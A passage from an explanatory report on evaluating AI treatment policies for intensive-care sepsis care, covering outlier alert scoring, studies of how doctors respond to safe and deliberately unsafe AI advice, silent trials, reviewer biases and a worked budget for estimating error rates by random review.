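Suppose 95% of similar patients receive aspirin, but this patient's doctor doesn't order it. The probability of that decision is 5%, so its anomaly score is 0.95.

The software doesn't raise an alert straight away. The next morning, it scores the same decision again using the patient's new state. The alert score is the lower of the two scores:

Alert(xₜ, yₜ₋₁) = min[Anom(xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁), Anom(xₜ, yₜ₋₁)]

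If the patient has started to bleed overnight, and only 30% of such patients receive aspirin, the second anomaly score is 0.30. The alert score is then also 0.30, and if the threshold is higher, the software sends no alert. Using the second score filters out some decisions by doctors who anticipated a problem before it was recorded. It also delays every alert by a day, which would be far too slow for vasopressors.

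In the undated short report *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues set a separate threshold for each treatment, limiting its alert rate to α times the rate at which doctors order it. With α = 0.05, a drug that doctors order for 40% of patients can trigger alerts for at most 2%. They kept only the models that predicted orders well, which left 156 of 1,075 medications and 99 of 222 laboratory tests. Such a system therefore covers only treatments that doctors order fairly predictably.

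The table shows how many alerts the clinicians considered useful in the three studies. The last two draw on the same 24,658 intensive-care stays.

| Study | Alerts judged | Clinicians | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauskrecht and colleagues, 2013 | 222 | 15 | 25–66% |
| Hauskrecht and colleagues, undated | 400 | 16 | 52% (medications 44%, laboratory tests 66%) |
| Hauskrecht and colleagues, 2016 | 240 | 18 | 44–71% (medications 31–61%, laboratory tests 44–75%) |

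In the heart-surgery study, the 66% figure came from the strongest outliers. In the 2016 study, the share of useful alerts also rose when the researchers made alerts rarer. Both results support reviewing the most unusual cases first. The higher figures for laboratory tests may partly reflect how easy it is to agree that a patient should have had one more blood test.

At α = 0.05, the undated report estimates 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. A 20-bed unit would get 11 to 19 alerts a day, and about half would be useful, which is a good share for a hospital alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden medication alerts in which the vast majority of overrides were appropriate.

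These percentages may not carry over to learned policies. A doctor who departs from usual care has seen the patient and may have a reason that isn't in the record, so some alerts will be false alarms. A policy uses only the recorded variables, so it can't have such a reason, and flags on its rare recommendations should be useful more often. But all 400 alerts in the undated report concerned omissions, and a clinician can recognise a forgotten drug more easily than judge whether an unusual dose would help. The panels also gave only their opinions on whether alerts were useful, which doesn't show that patients came to harm.

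### What a recommendation does to a prescription

If doctors reliably ignored bad advice, a faulty policy would do little damage and review before deployment would matter less. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much doctors change their prescriptions when they see the AI Clinician's doses. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients from a set of 24. Depending on the patient, the doctor saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation listing the variables that had mattered most to the recommendation.

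| Information shown | Average change in fluid, mL per hour | Average change in vasopressor, micrograms per kilogram per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are absolute differences from the doses chosen by doctors who saw the same patient without advice, so some of the 90 millilitres is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. There were about 14 prescriptions per patient for each kind of information. If individual doctors' doses have a standard deviation of 200 millilitres per hour, two groups of 14 with identical information would differ by about 60 millilitres per hour on average. The significance tests still suggest that the AI's doses influenced the doctors.

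Explanations had no measurable additional effect. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice, so clinicians' own reports are a poor measure of whether an explanation helps.

Prescriptions varied more from doctor to doctor when the suggested vasopressor dose was higher than what unadvised doctors gave, and less when it was lower. Some doctors may have followed the higher dose while others refused it. A policy that recommends more vasopressor than usual could therefore make a patient's treatment depend more on which doctor is on duty.

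### Unsafe advice in a simulated unit

Nagendran and colleagues tested ordinary output from the AI Clinician. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, from the same group, tested deliberately unsafe advice in a hospital simulation suite. A doctor examined a mannequin and its charts in six common sepsis scenarios, such as pneumonia, an infected heart valve and a perforated bowel. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked for a fluid and vasopressor prescription for the next hour. The doctor then saw a recommendation designed to be either safe or unsafe. Colleagues of the researchers who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

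*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports on 38 doctors who each prescribed in six scenarios, before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 cases (46%, 95% interval 40% to 52%). They rejected most, but not all, of the unsafe recommendations. Doctors whose first prescriptions were further from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital can't assume that only doctors with unusual habits are at risk of accepting it.

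Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked. Whether a recommendation was safe affected both the doctors' attention to it and their wish to ask a senior colleague. They evidently noticed something wrong in many of the unsafe cases.

The simulation probably overstates how well doctors protect patients. Each doctor saw six cases, so even one unsafe recommendation is a rate of 17%, which should be high enough to keep doctors alert. In a hospital, a doctor might see hundreds of reasonable recommendations before a dangerous one. Doctors in the simulation also prescribed before seeing the recommendation, so they had their own decision to compare it with, which a busy doctor may not have.

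Expertise also affects how well clinicians recognize bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice on a skin problem. They also cite a radiology study in which specialists rejected poor advice much more often than non-specialists but were still susceptible to it, and a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.

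### Advice that doctors follow in part

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use a sepsis recommendation system on real patient cases. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but many followed parts of it and rejected or delayed others, which the researchers call negotiation. Explanations generally raised clinicians' confidence in the system but didn't necessarily lead them to follow a particular recommendation.

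*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* measured how partly accepting AI advice affects the quality of decisions. Its model finds the 100 most similar recorded situations, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. In the retrospective evaluation, the model's policy scored 2.97 points above clinicians overall (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61), but 1.43 points below them for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely (interval −4.21 to 1.83).

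The researchers selected six such difficult cases for an experiment with 228 American critical-care doctors in late 2025. For each patient, five experienced specialists first rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments from 1 (most likely harmful) to 7 (most likely helpful), without seeing the model's output. The treatment with the highest rating counted as optimal.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices by doctors | Expected if doctors always followed it |
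|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made decisions significantly better or worse than no advice. The 56.3% is still striking because the recommendations were poor. With advice, doctors chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without it, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Doctors seem to have avoided worse results by adjusting the poor recommendations. When the recommendation was poor, the share of doctors who chose a neighbouring treatment on the grid of fluids and vasopressors rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this change alone was not significant (p = 0.09). Those neighbouring choices were optimal far more often than choices further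 away.

This worked because the best treatment in these cases was often next to a bad recommendation, but with only six cases, that may be luck. A compromise would still have been wrong for the heart-surgery patient, whose doctors were removing fluid. A doctor who dropped the vasopressor and halved the fluid would have given her 424 millilitres she had no clear need for.

Warnings can also mislead. When the list of options to avoid contained good treatments, the share of doctors who chose a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Showing rarity flags at the bedside might discourage sound but uncommon treatments in the same way. It is safer to show the flags to reviewers who have time to check them.

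### Recording recommendations without showing them

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients and stores its output without showing it to the treating team. A learned policy has to work with the data available at that moment, when laboratory results may be late and diagnoses missing. Researchers can also ask doctors the same day why they chose a different treatment. That would recover some of the reasons that Zhang and colleagues failed to find in the notes of 50 patients. A silent trial can't show how patients would have responded to the policy's treatment, or how doctors would have responded to its advice.

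A trial that began in Pittsburgh in June 2025 is testing outlier alerts about clinicians' decisions, as in Hauskrecht's studies, and combines a silent phase with an open one. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the researchers plan to include 3,000 patients. Study clinicians review about 30 alerts per intensive-care unit per day and reveal about 5 to the treating team. TrialX's *real time noma evaluation* adds that a clinician first checks each alert against the patient's record and, if it seems relevant, discusses it with the treating clinician, who decides what to do. The main outcome is how often clinicians act after a revealed alert compared with a withheld one.

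The withheld alerts matter because a panel can't tell which problems the treating team would have fixed anyway. Suppose clinicians correct 40 of 100 problems when nobody mentions them and 60 of 100 when someone does. A panel might call all 100 alerts useful, but revealing them led to only 20 more corrections. The trial has no masking, so the screening clinicians probably know which beds are in the open phase, and this could affect which alerts they judge relevant. The planned completion date for the main outcome was 30 June 2026, and the registry record contains no results.

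Withholding a policy's recommendations from the treating team raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent and equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which option is better that justifies a randomised trial. The problem is smaller for an unproven policy's rare recommendations, because there is no good reason to think patients are worse off without them. It becomes serious when a study clinician sees a stored recommendation that points to a real oversight in care. A silent trial therefore needs a rule for when to tell the treating team about a recommendation.

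Such trials would fill a large gap. As late as 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* described most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

### What can distort a reviewer's verdict

A retrospective reviewer can take more time over a recommendation than a doctor at the bedside, but cannot examine the patient or talk to the nurse. Doctors spent about 80 seconds per case in Nagendran's experiment and a median of 106 seconds in the experiment on complex cases, while a reviewer can spend half an hour with the full notes. The reviewer may therefore catch faults that a doctor in a hurry would miss, so a successful review does not show that doctors will catch them too.

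The reviewer may also know how the stay ended, as Ji and colleagues did for both of their patients. A recommended drug can easily seem unnecessary if the patient recovered without it, or like a missed chance if the patient died. Showing reviewers only the record up to the time of the decision, and revealing the rest after they give a verdict, avoids this problem. This takes some care, because a discharge summary mixes early findings with things the doctors learned later.

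Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the experiment on complex cases, doctors without advice chose, as a group, an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite a study of North Carolina hospitals that found medical error rates of about 6% when external reviewers judged the records and 16% when internal reviewers did. The choice of reviewer could change a policy's apparent error rate just as much, so at least two people should judge each case independently.

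It makes more sense to ask reviewers whether a recommendation is likely to harm the patient than whether it matches their own first choice. Unaided doctors missed the top-rated treatment in 53% of the complex cases, yet the specialists rated at least three treatments per patient as somewhat likely to help. A reviewer who rejects everything except their own first choice would fail most doctors as well as the policy. Reviewers should also apply the question about harm to what the clinicians did.

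Reviewers could be harsher or more lenient on a recommendation because a computer produced it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania plan to remove this influence by hiding the source. In their protocol, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (ARDS is a form of severe lung failure), clinicians rate the safety and appropriateness of treatment plans and guess whether a person or a computer made them. According to the registry copy on Syfrah, the clinicians will read the plans as part of written critical-care cases. The safety ratings are better evidence than the guesses of whether the computer's plans are good, since a policy that copied clinicians' bad habits would also produce plans that pass for a person's.

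A plausible explanation can also bias a reviewer's judgment. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which explanations increased the influence of AI advice, whether or not the explanations were good. Reviewers can also think of an explanation themselves. A doctor who sees a high vasopressor dose can usually find one low blood pressure reading in a long chart that seems to justify it. To guard against this, reviewers could write down what they would do, and which treatments they would consider harmful, before they see the recommendation or any reason for it.

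### A review budget

Flagged cases are selected because they look suspicious, so estimating a policy's overall error rate also requires a random sample of unflagged cases. *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care Using a Statistical Approach* (Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues, 2010) is a small precedent, in which physicians reviewed 12 flagged and 12 unflagged intensive-care cases.

The budget below is an original calculation, not a result from any of these studies. An error here is a recommendation that reviewers judge likely to harm the patient. If the true error rate among unflagged recommendations is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

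p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 4.9% for 60 cases and would be 22% for 12. The hours in the table assume that two clinicians each spend 30 minutes on every case.

| Unflagged cases reviewed | Upper limit if no errors | Upper limit if one error | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 30 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 60 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 150 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 300 |

With 100 hours, a team could review 60 unflagged and 40 flagged recommendations. Suppose the flag covers 26% of all decisions, which is about the share in the hundred states that Ji and colleagues examined. If reviewers find errors in 20 of the 40 flagged cases and none of the 60 others, the estimated overall error rate is

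0.26 × 50% + 0.74 × 0% = 13%

Combining the most extreme limits of both samples gives a range of about 9% to 21%. Reviewing only the flagged cases would have given 50%. The calculation works only if the 40 cases are a random sample of the flagged ones. A team that wants to read the most alarming cases first should do so separately and leave them out of the estimate. Each case should also come from a different patient, because recommendations within one stay tend to share the same faults.

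If reviewers find no errors in 60 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is still 4.9%. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the average stay had 13 time steps. If errors occurred independently in 4.9% of recommendations, 48% of such stays would contain at least one. In practice errors would cluster in certain states and affect fewer patients, but the limit per decision still understates the risk over a whole stay. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters, because bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error. To find them, a team has to rely on flags and on rules such as the hazard scenarios.

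The arithmetic assumes that reviewers are always right. If they notice only half of the harmful recommendations, the upper limit after 60 cases with no objections is 9.7%, not 4.9%. If they wrongly object to 5% of sound recommendations, even a perfect policy has a 95% chance of getting at least one objection in 60 cases. Adding a few cases with known errors, and some that a panel has already judged sound, would show how often reviewers make each mistake.

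Using all the available review time at once is also wasteful. If the first few flagged cases reveal a fault that affects every patient, such as the artificial discharges in the AI Clinician's model, the team should correct it before reviewing more cases. The corrected policy will recommend different treatments and trigger different flags, so the team has to estimate its error rate from a new random sample.
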